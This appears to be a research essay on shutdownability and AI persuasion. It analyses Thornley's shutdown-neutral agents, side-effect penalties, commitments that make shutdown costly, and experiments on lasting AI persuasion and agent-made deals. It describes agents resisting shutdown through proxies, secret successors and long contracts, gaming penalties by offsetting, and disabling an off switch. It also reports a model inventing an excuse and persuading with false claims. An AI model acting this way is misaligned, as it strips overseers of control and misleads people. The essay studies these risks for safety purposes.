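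"Preference" here means only reliable choice, so a developer can train an agent to satisfy POST. The developer runs the agent repeatedly in the same situation, wipes its memory each time and lowers its reward whenever it picks a length it has picked before. The agent's best policy is then to choose lengths at random. Thornley reports that this training works in simple reinforcement learners.

Outside training, an agent usually can't choose exactly when it stops, only make some stopping times more likely. Thornley proves that an agent is "neutral" if it satisfies POST and some further conditions that competent agents should meet anyway. A neutral agent never gives up anything it values just to shift probability between trajectory lengths. In his example, a neutral agent that cares only about paperclips would allow shutdown rather than give up one paperclip to resist it.

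| | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips will resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options within each column and allows shutdown because that is the better option in both. If the conference agent were neutral, it would not spend an hour persuading the volunteer to plead with the treasurer on its behalf, because it could use that hour to fill the hall.

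This depends on the agent having to give something up to resist shutdown, and sometimes it doesn't have to. Thornley imagines an agent that builds its paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the shutdown button. Similarly, warm, chatty emails could recruit more helpers and also make them fond of the agent, in which case a neutral agent would have no reason to write more coolly. Public resistance to retiring a model could arise this way without any model having sought it.

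Neutral agents may also make arrangements in advance. In another of Thornley's examples, a money-making agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if a coin toss goes well. The robot raises the chance of a $3 payment from 10% to 40%. The agent's expected total stays at $2 if it stops early but rises from $2.50 to about $3.33 if it stops late. It therefore builds the robot if doing so is free, but not if it costs $1. Thornley concludes that people can deter such schemes by making them expensive.

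If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, the break-even cost on those figures is about 42 cents, and an email asking the volunteer to lobby the treasurer if tickets sell well can cost less than that. Thornley also expects the cheapest scheme to be an open one that overseers can notice. Overseers could find this email in the charity's sent folder, but only if they looked there. The volunteer could also refuse or forward the email to the treasurer, which the robot would not do.

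### Messages that pay off after shutdown

This leaves open whether a neutral agent would still try to influence events after it has stopped. Suppose the charity will switch the agent off at five no matter what the agent does, and the agent has time for one more email. It could ask three regular helpers to sign up right away, or ask the volunteer to recruit her friends.

| | Helpers by five o'clock | Further helpers by 14 May | Total |
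|---|---|---|---|
| Email the regular helpers | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Email the volunteer | 1 | 8 | 9 |

Both trajectories have the same length, so POST allows the agent to prefer either, and its choice depends on what the developer counts. In Thornley's earlier post, *The shutdown problem*, a trajectory is a list of utilities, one for each step before shutdown, and nothing later adds to the total. An agent that ranks trajectories by that total emails the regular helpers. If the developer counts everyone who turns up in May, the agent emails the volunteer. The 2025 paper allows almost any preferences between trajectories of equal length, and one of its main examples is an agent that prefers a larger bank balance for its user. In its worked examples, all the money arrives before shutdown, but a developer could count later deposits without violating POST.

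So an agent can be completely indifferent to its own shutdown and still choose its words to influence what people do afterwards. If its objective counted only what happens before shutdown, it would lose that incentive, as the agent in the sealed room did when the door was locked. But the charity's agent would then get no credit for a full hall and, like the gym's agent, could still gain from making rash promises.

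A commenter on *The shutdown problem* extended this argument with a case in which a paperclip-making agent secretly builds a successor that will go on making paperclips. Shutting down the original then makes no difference to the total number of paperclips. Secrecy helps even if the original ignores its own shutdown, because people who knew about the successor would fight it. Thornley called this a nice point and said he would think more about such cases. He replied provisionally that an agent that acts openly and is still running has good evidence that people will cooperate, which favours acting openly.

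The later paper also offers reassurance about successors. An agent can easily copy itself, but its copies will be neutral too. To make a capable successor that isn't neutral, it would probably have to set up a training process, which is difficult and which people could watch for. Persuasion removes most of this reassurance. The volunteer isn't a copy of the agent and doesn't need to be trained, and the email that recruits her looks like the others the charity asked for. The charity is protected because she thinks for herself and doesn't particularly care about paperclips.

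### A penalty for side effects, applied to a promise

Developers could instead discourage lasting changes directly, whatever the agent values. A side effect is a change in the world that the agent's task did not call for, such as a vase broken on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

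total reward = task reward − β · d(s; b)

Here *s* is the state of the world after the agent's action, *b* is a baseline state to compare it with, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. To define *d*, they first measure how easily the agent could get from any state *x* to any state *y*:

R(x; y) = the maximum, over the agent's policies, of E[γ^N]

*N* is the number of steps the journey takes, and γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. If γ is 1, R is simply the agent's best chance of ever reaching *y*. Relative reachability is then the average loss of access across all the states in the set S:

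d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over every state y in S

Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so the agent receives a larger penalty. Krakovna and colleagues favour a "stepwise inaction" baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

Suppose the conference agent promises the speaker £600. A simple model has four states: no promise, a promise outstanding, a promise kept and a promise broken. We assume that γ is 1 and that the speaker never releases the charity from the promise. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all four states, since it could make the promise later. Once it has sent the email, it can never return to "no promise". Losing one state in four makes *d* ¼, so with β at 40 the penalty for the promise is 10 points. The agent will make the promise only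 if securing the speaker is worth more than 10 points. This result is sensible, and it counts the promise as a real change to the world before any money has moved.

It works only because the model includes the promise. A more natural description of the charity's affairs might list its bank balance, calendar and sent folder, but leave out the speaker's expectation of £600, which is what makes the promise matter. The balance and calendar are the same whether or not the speaker expects the money. The promise adds an email to the sent folder, but a thank-you note would add one too.

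Adding people's beliefs to the state description makes the number of possible states enormous. Ten people with ten yes-or-no beliefs each give 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations, and the exact calculation needs the reachability between every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is already intractable in anything more complex than the small grid worlds they tested. They suggest using a representative set of states and learning from human feedback which ones matter most. That might work for promises if the people giving feedback thought to ask about the speaker.

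Even a complete description would leave a problem, because R depends on the agent's own best policy. If the agent is persuasive enough to be sure of talking the speaker out of his fee, it can get back to "no promise", and *d* falls to zero. The formula therefore penalizes an agent less for making promises to people if it is better at persuading them.

Much of the harm from a promise also comes late. Immediately after the email goes out, the charity can still pay, and the speaker has not yet turned down other work. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem with a vase that an agent places on a conveyor belt. The vase is intact when the agent lets go and breaks two steps later, when the breakage is also part of the baseline. They solve this by rolling both states forward, with the agent doing nothing further in either, and comparing what follows. They discount later steps, so a permanent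 change that begins *k* steps ahead gets γ^k times the weight of an immediate one, where γ is now the discount factor for the forecast.

With a γ of 0.99 and steps of one day, a broken promise twelve weeks ahead keeps 43% of its weight. If each step is a minute, a change that begins eight hours later keeps less than 1%, and a promise broken in May has almost no weight. The agent's forecast of what would happen if it did nothing also has to be right. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model for this, which is feasible for a conveyor belt, but nobody has such a model of a speaker deciding whether to take another booking.

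An agent can also be rewarded for sending a second message that cancels the first if the developer's baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline with a vase that was about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt. The agent earned 50 points for rescuing it. Under the discounted relative reachability penalty, the agent lifted the vase off, collected its points and put it back on the belt to break, because the vase was broken in the baseline. They call this "offsetting".

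An email agent could do the same to the speaker. Suppose it earns 50 points when he accepts, then loses 2 points for each day the world differs from one in which it never contacted him. If it keeps its promise for 84 days, it ends up 118 points down. If it cancels the talk the next day, it ends up 48 points up. The cancellation counts as a complete repair if the state description leaves out the invitation he declined overnight.

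Stepwise inaction removes this incentive because the agent is penalized for the promise only once, when it makes it. With that baseline, the vase stayed safe under every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested. But the agent also gains nothing by correcting its real mistakes. If it has given the speaker the wrong date, the formula compares sending a correction with leaving the error alone, and counts only losses. A correction can at best avoid a penalty, so the developer would have to reward corrections separately.

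Handing work to others weakens the penalty further. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes how subagents can undermine penalties of this general kind. Under stepwise inaction, a person could have the same effect. Once the volunteer has read her email, she will ring her friends whether or not the agent does anything more, so her calls appear on both sides of every later comparison. The agent is penalized for them only if it foresaw them when it wrote to her.

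A penalty on side effects does not make an agent shutdownable either. Krakovna and colleagues also ran a test in which the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. The agent disabled the switch when the penalty used the formula above and a baseline in which the agent never acts. It left the switch alone when the penalty covered gains in reachability as well as losses, but they warn that this version can also interfere with changes people want.

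### Commitments that make stopping expensive

An agent can be willing to stop while its operator grows reluctant to stop it. Soares and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they ask what shutdown should mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building. If the agent immediately gives up control of its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

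The problem also arises with agents that build nothing but make commitments. Suppose the charity had let the conference agent run for a week and pay the bills.

| Day | What the agent does | Owed that evening | People owed money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Books the hall for £900 | £900 | 1 |
| Tuesday | Promises the speaker £600 | £1,500 | 2 |
| Wednesday | Orders 120 lunches at £9 | £2,580 | 3 |
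| Thursday | Hires two stewards for £120 each | £2,820 | 5 |
| Friday | Pays for the hall | £1,920 | 4 |

If the charity stops the agent on Monday evening, one person is affected. If it waits until Thursday, a fee, two sets of wages and a catering order would be left with nobody assigned to deal with them, and five people would have a reason to object. They needn't care about the agent; the stewards, for example, would want their wages just as much from a human organiser. An agent with real staff and suppliers could build up such obligations for months just by doing its job.

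An obvious reply is that the charity can take over the commitments. The debt was naturally the charity's all along, so it owes the £2,820 on Thursday whether or not the agent is running. Shutdown adds only the work of the handover and whatever goes wrong before the charity takes over. A treasurer with a list of five names could probably deal with that in an hour.

This reply seems correct for the charity, but it works only if the list exists and somebody has time to work through it. At ten minutes each, five obligations take 50 minutes, but one promise to each of 3,000 customers takes 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. Some promises may also be impossible for the staff to keep, such as answering every question within a minute at any time of night. The operator can make the handover easier by recording each commitment as the agent makes it and refusing any that the staff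 could not keep.

Thornley's neutral agents would not sacrifice anything to accumulate obligations as protection against shutdown. But if hiring people is the best way to do the job, the agents would have no reason to avoid the obligations that come with it. To prevent cases like the factory built on top of the button, Thornley recommends several separate ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. This won't help in the charity example, because the button there already works and the treasurer doesn't want to press it.

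A rule of letting the agent finish what it has promised before stopping it is risky if the agent isn't neutral. The conference agent could delay its own shutdown by a year by signing a twelve-month catering contract on Wednesday.

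## Experiments on how long AI persuasion lasts

An agent may gain by influencing people and still have no lasting effect on them, because they may soon forget its message. Most experiments on how long the influence lasts have so far used chatbots and paid volunteers. Researchers ask people to rate their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, have them talk with a language model for a few minutes, then ask again right afterward and weeks or months later. A randomly chosen control group usually talks with a model about something unrelated. The persuasive effect at each point is the difference between the two groups' average answers.

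In these trials, the researchers told the models what to argue for, so the results can show that a conversation affected people later, but not that a model would try to cause such effects unprompted. Many trials also have no follow-up after the conversation ends. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which tested manipulative conversations on 1,035 people, says it did not measure whether the changes in belief lasted even a few hours.

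### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

The best-known early trial with a follow-up is reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The participants each believed a conspiracy theory. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, argued against each person's theory over three rounds, using evidence chosen for that person, while a control group had an unrelated conversation. Belief fell by about 20%, so someone who started at 80 would typically end at about 64. In the first of two experiments, the effect was still there when the researchers asked again after 10 days and after two months.

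The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening rules differed between the manuscript and the analysis, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and the reduction is still about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. The immediate effect therefore looks secure, but the evidence that it lasts is weaker because it comes only from people in the smaller experiment who answered the later surveys.

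The same approach works on conspiracy theories that are still emerging (Uko 2026, *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*). *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested it on 789 US adults in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024. Chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) showed in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

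### Political opinions after one month

Changes in people's opinions about policy seem to fade faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 UK adults. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

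In the first of the three experiments, which had 29,560 participants, some people talked with GPT-4o and others read a 200-word message it had written. The conversation moved opinions 2.94 points more than the message did, making it 41% more persuasive, which implies an effect of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. A month later, the researchers followed up with people who had talked with GPT-4o. They found that 36% of the immediate effect remained in one set of conversations, on 10 issues, and 42% in a second set, on a much wider range of issues. At those rates, about 4 points of an initial 10-point shift would remain after a month.

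The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while tailoring the argument to the person never added more than a point. The more persuasive methods also tended to produce less accurate claims. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The retention figures cover only opinions, so they don't show how many of the false claims people still believed a month later.

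Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tried to change how people felt about candidates during the 2024 US presidential race and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to a model that argued for one of the top two candidates, so the groups who heard opposing cases can be compared.

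In the US trial, more than 2,300 people talked with a chatbot for about six minutes. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, people who heard the case for the candidate they opposed moved towards that candidate by almost 4 points in one camp and about 2.3 in the other. People who heard the case for their own candidate barely moved. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the paper, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai report that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. For the larger shift, that is a little over one point on a 100-point scale. The models moved people by 10 points or more on a Massachusetts ballot measure, perhaps because voters had weaker opinions about it than about Trump.

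### Political opinions after ten months

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up of these experiments. It compared several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders, from ordinary volunteers to world-champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The persuaders discussed ten UK policies, while the control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The models were more persuasive than every group of humans, even when the humans had weeks to prepare and could win £1,000.

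In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants back. Of the 4,055 people in the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 responded, 5 to 10 months after their conversations and typically after 10. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The researchers could not distinguish the remaining human effect from zero.

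Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered this follow-up (publicly committed in advance to how they would run it), but they reused the preregistered analysis. People who had talked with a model came back at the same rate as people who had talked with a human. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This seems right for the 1.9 points that lasted, but we can't infer much from it about the other 11, some of which may have been politeness.

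### Calculating a retention rate

A retention rate is the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect. For the models in the ten-month follow-up:

1.9 ÷ 12.9 ≈ 0.15

About 15% of the effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues report 14%, presumably because they divided the unrounded figures. For the human persuaders, about 5% of the effect remained (0.4 ÷ 7.3).

These retention rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3, so the models' retention rate could be anywhere from 3% to 26%, even if we treat the 12.9 as exact. The same calculation for the humans gives a range from below zero to 26%. The models' effect was larger than the humans' at both times, but we can't conclude that it faded more slowly.

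Both effects have to be measured against the control group. Suppose a conversation raises average support for a policy from 50 to 63, and ten months later support is at 55. If favourable news has meanwhile raised the control group from 50 to 53, only 2 of the 13 points still come from the conversation, a rate of 15%. Ignoring the control group would give 5 points, or 38%. The rate compares group averages, so it does not show whether everybody kept a small part of the change or a few people kept all of it.

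Small trials can produce retention rates above 100%. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested about 50 people, each of whom talked with both a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one. On its index of persuasion, the persuasive chatbot scored 0.087 immediately afterward and the neutral one −0.020, a gap of 0.107. Two weeks later the scores were 0.158 and 0.030, a gap of 0.128, so the retention rate is 120%. The later result only just reached statistical significance, and chance could easily account for the growth, though the effect may really have grown as people thought the conversation over.

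*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment that used conversations to make 400 people more willing to admit that they might be wrong. After 14 days, the retention ratio was 1.02, so the best estimate is that none of the effect was lost. However, the 95% confidence interval for the change between the two measurements just includes a loss of nearly half the effect.

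| Trial | People | Comparison group | Immediate effect | Delay | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy beliefs, Costello and colleagues | 748 | Unrelated conversation | Belief down about 20% | 2 months | Effect still present |
| UK policies, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Those of 29,560 who talked with GPT-4o and came back | No persuasive conversation | About 10 points | 1 month | 36–42% |
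| US election, Lin and colleagues | Over 2,300 | Model arguing for the other candidate | About 2 to 4 points among opponents | 1 month | About a third |
| UK policies, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 2,782 | Non-political conversation | 12.9 points | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Moral judgements | About 50 | Neutral chatbot | 0.107 on an index | 2 weeks | 120% |
| Intellectual humility | 400 | Control group | 0.187 on a rating scale | 2 weeks | 102% |

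It isn't clear why the effect on conspiracy beliefs held up so well. One possible reason is that believers who hear a good answer to the specific evidence behind a theory may never hear a rebuttal of that answer, while people with opinions on immigration or tax will hear the other side again within days. The trials also differ in their models, participants and questions, and any of these differences could be responsible.

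### Two measurements don't give the shape of the decay

A retention rate describes only one moment, so effects that changed in very different ways over time can have the same rate. All three rows below start at 12.9 points and reach 1.9 after ten months.

| How the effect fades | After 1 month | After 10 months | After 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the same proportion each month | 10.7 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
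| By the same number of points each month | 11.8 | 1.9 | 0 |
| All in the first week, then no further | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

In the first row the effect halves about every 3.6 months. For a campaign with an election a month away, the effect would be huge under the first row and modest under the last. Only the last row would concern someone worried about permanent changes in opinion. The two measurements can't show which row is right, because every row fits them perfectly.

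Results from the other trials suggest that the effect may drop steeply at first. If it shrank by the same proportion every month, 83% of it should remain after one month, but in the two trials with one-month follow-ups, only between a third and 42% remained. An effect that fell to 40% of its original size in the first month and to 14% by the tenth would have shrunk by only about 11% a month after the first. This estimate combines results from different people, models and issues, so it is little more than a guess.

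A better test would survey the same people several times after one conversation, or survey different randomly chosen groups at different times so that earlier surveys don't remind people of the argument. *Talk2AI* (2026) criticises measuring attitude change at a single end-point, and offers records of people who discussed one topic with a model across four weeks. These records are useful for studying how persuasion builds up, but less useful for studying how it fades, because each new conversation can renew the effect of the last.

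### From changed opinions to changed conduct

An email agent's task is more often to get people to do something than to change their opinions. The volunteer's opinion of housing policy matters little to the conference unless she picks up the phone. Until recently, though, researchers mostly measured AI's effects on opinions.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a petition site and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind it. In the first experiment, people who talked with a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had a neutral conversation, and they gave the organisation an average of 8p more from their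 bonus. In the second experiment, they were 19.7 points more likely to sign.

The researchers then found no sign that the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. With so few data points, neither figure rules out a moderate relationship (by the usual approximation, the first is compatible with anything from about −0.47 to 0.55). Comparing individual strategies is more informative. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of the eight at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act gained 21.2, and a mixture of every strategy gained 23.7.

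In exploratory analyses, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the difference between persuading voters and getting supporters to turn out. A study that measured only opinions would therefore have missed much of the models' effect, and a charity could have learned very little from it about which email would recruit the most helpers.

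A shopping experiment found a similar gap. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro secretly marked a fifth of an ebook catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 regular readers choose a book to receive. Of those who used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. The chatbot users enjoyed the experience more, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to say they would read it.

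Salvi and colleagues then offered everybody a dollar for their book, and between 30% and 39% kept it. After the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. So roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds, and the rest stuck with a choice that a sponsor had probably influenced. But all this happened in one sitting, so the experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot would influence their next purchase.

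The evidence on voting is weaker still. Lin and colleagues analysed effects on voting likelihood and vote choice, but they relied on people's own answers and did not observe actual voting.

Only the donation experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans* measured the same behavior again months later. Its 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3p more than the control group, and those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave 6.6p more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

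The willingness to give had apparently faded, but Save the Children still had the first donation. An action can keep having effects after the opinion or mood behind it has gone. The petition signers had also given campaigners their email addresses, and might hear from them for years. Getting someone to act promptly may therefore matter more to an agent's lasting influence than having most of its persuasive effect persist. The effects of promises might last longer than either, because the person waiting for a promise to be kept has a reason to remember it.

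### Applying the results to an unrequested email

The people in these trials had agreed to take part and expected to be paid for their attention. Someone who receives an unrequested email has no such agreement or payment, and may delete it unread. Suppose an agent emails a 200-word argument to 1,000 people and one in five reads it. If it moves those readers by 7 points, as GPT-4o's message did, the average effect across all recipients is 1.4 points. If 40% of that effect remains after a month, it is about half a point. Field trials would have to test whether strangers answer such emails at all.

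The 40% figure also comes from conversations, so it may not apply to emails, which are usually shorter and go one way. In the 2026 trials, the models averaged 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to the length and speed of human debaters, they made only about 12 claims and lost 4.2 points of persuasive effect, which was their whole advantage over the best-prepared humans. But *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that written messages alone changed attitudes in experiments with 4,829 participants. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Conversation probably helps, since the trials that found an advantage were large,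 but it isn't essential.

Consent could affect the result in either direction. In the election trials, participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, and the effects may not carry over to real politics (Nature Asia, 2025). People who expect persuasion can try to resist it, but the reader of a friendly email has no reason to. Still, a warning may not protect people much. When Salvi and colleagues told shoppers that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books as sponsored, 55.5% still chose one, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

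The follow-up samples are also selective. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that long studies lose participants, attract only people willing to join, and may change how people behave because they know researchers are recording them. People who answer a survey ten months later may also have found the original conversation unusually interesting, which would make their retention rate higher than the rate for all participants.

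Trust depends on who the recipient thinks is writing, though knowing that the writer is an AI seems to matter little. In a trial described in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, belief fell by about 12 points whether the researchers introduced the model as an AI or as a human. Suspicion of the AI's motives matters more, as the title of *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* indicates. A stranger's email about politics may well arouse that suspicion, but one that seems to come from a charity the reader already helps probably won't. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective.

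The trials could therefore underestimate the effect on the conference volunteer. She already cares about housing, like the supporters who supplied most of the extra signatures, and the agent is asking her to make a few phone calls rather than change her mind. The email also stays in her inbox, where she can reread it in April. And the agent can write to her every week for as long as it runs, whereas these retention rates mostly measure how much of the effect remains after a single conversation.

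## Experiments on keeping agreements made by AI

An agreement can affect what people do later without changing anyone's opinion. By May the hall manager may have forgotten everything in the conference agent's email except the date, but if she unlocks the doors on the 14th, she is still carrying out what the agent arranged. One experiment used real goods to test whether people carry out agreements that software made for them.

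### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude buy and sell their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions, and each person got a budget of $100.

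The agents traded in Slack, the company's chat system. A program gave them turns at random, and on each turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could step in once trading began, and the agents never checked with the people they represented, even to get a sale approved. Anthropic says it doesn't think anyone should deploy agents this way in the real world.

Four separate markets ran at once, with the same people in each. Only one was real, meaning that people would hand over the goods sold in it, and Anthropic didn't reveal which one until participants had finished a survey about all four. In the real market, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. The average person took part in between five and six of these deals, as buyer or seller. The participants then brought their things to a party and exchanged them.

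Some deals involved no money. One employee's agent offered a free day out with her dog, and another employee's agent accepted after a long discussion, in which it apologised for a slow reply by claiming to have been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic thinks Claude made this up because it was playing the part of a person online. The agents agreed on a date, and both employees went on the outing with the dog. The outing was a later effect of the agents' conversation, but the aim came from the dog's owner, who had wanted her agent to arrange something like it.

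Another agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The short interview had given the agent little information, and Anthropic concedes that a person probably wouldn't have bought the same board twice. Anthropic's photograph shows him holding the duplicate. His own wishes are a weaker explanation for this exchange than for the dog outing, though he was spending money the experiment had given him.

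### Stronger agents made better deals

In two of the other markets, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, or Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Among 44 items that Opus sold in one market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more. Across all the sales, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial because the median price was only $12. One person's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

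The participants didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that chance could easily produce. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference to its results.

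This suggests that people might keep a bad deal because they can't tell it is bad. But the experiment didn't test that, because every agent in the real market used Opus, and the bicycle's owner never had to sell it for $38. People may also examine a deal more closely when they are about to lose something by it than when they are rating four sets of results in a survey.

### What the exchange party could not test

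Anthropic reports that people exchanged their goods, but not how many of the 186 deals ended in an exchange. It calls a deal "completed" when two agents have agreed to it. The blogger dgallitelli, who summarises the study's technical appendix in detail, doesn't report how many exchanges took place either. The published figures would be the same even if a few sellers had failed to hand over their goods.

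Most of the usual ways to break a deal were also missing. Anthropic handled the payments by giving each person a gift card for $100, plus the price of anything they had sold and minus the price of anything they had bought. Someone who bought a $60 snowboard and sold a $20 lamp would get a card for $60. Buyers therefore couldn't refuse to pay, whereas in an ordinary sale they might have second thoughts before handing over the money. The main remaining risk was that a seller wouldn't hand over the item.

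The participants had other reasons to turn up. They had volunteered, Anthropic had promised them that the exchanges would really happen, and anyone who backed out would have let down a colleague they might see the next day. A stranger selling a sofa online has none of these reasons, though he may have a legal duty to deliver it.

The study also had no comparison group of people who had made their own deals. If 95% of the exchanges went ahead, we wouldn't know whether that was high or low, because nearly everyone might keep a deal with a colleague however they made it. A better test would randomly assign half the participants to bargain for themselves, leave all participants to pay each other, and count how many people in each group failed to deliver or pay.

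### Playing fair with a machine

Laboratory experiments do have comparison groups. Many of them use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. A recent version paid these points:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 30 | 0 |
| You defect | 37 | 17 |

In a single round, defecting always earns more, but two players who both cooperate do better than two who both defect.

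In 2021 Karpus and colleagues reported what is known as algorithm exploitation. In games played once and without conversation, people expected an AI partner to cooperate as often as a human one, but they cooperated with the AI less and felt less guilty about taking advantage of it. Distrust therefore can't explain the difference. Psychologists now call this lower cooperation with machines the "machine penalty". The later study *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that it isn't universal. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes from this research that people can respond to what a partner does without feeling that they owe the partner anything.

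Those players had no chance to agree on anything beforehand. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, let people talk to their partner first. They had 234 people play seven games for money, most of them against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and told them what they were playing against. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. People cooperated in 49% of rounds without conversation, 84% with one chat before the game, and 85% with a chat before every round. The machine penalty disappeared when people could chat. Those who chatted with the AI before every round cooperated slightly more than those who did so with another person, though the difference had faded by the last three games.

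It would be a mistake to conclude that people felt bound by what they had agreed. At an 80% chance of continuing, a game lasts five rounds on average. A player who cooperates throughout with a cooperative partner can expect

30 × 5 = 150 points.

A player who defects at once, against a partner who never cooperates again, can expect

37 + 17 × 4 = 105 points.

It was therefore in people's interest to keep the agreement if they thought the model would go on punishing them for breaking it, as it often did. In the games without chat, once the model had started punishing a defection, it usually continued to the end.

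Anwar and Georgalos also compared what players said with what they did, and report that players kept 94 to 98% of their conditional promises (to cooperate as long as the partner did) but carried out only half of their threats to punish a defection. These figures combine messages from people and GPT-5.2 and mostly describe how the model behaved, so they are weak evidence that people keep promises to AI. In the games with a single chat, the percentages imply that people made only about 23 of the 441 conditional promises, and GPT-5.2 made the rest. People also made at most about 14 of the 108 threats that could be checked. GPT-5.2's promises were also easy to keep, because it only had to choose one of two options. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found models promising reminders that they had no way to send.

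When people chatted with the machine once before playing, cooperation broke down in 27% of games, and the person defected first in 82% of those. So in roughly one game in five, the person took advantage of a machine they had talked with and usually found cooperative.

### Promises to a debt collector

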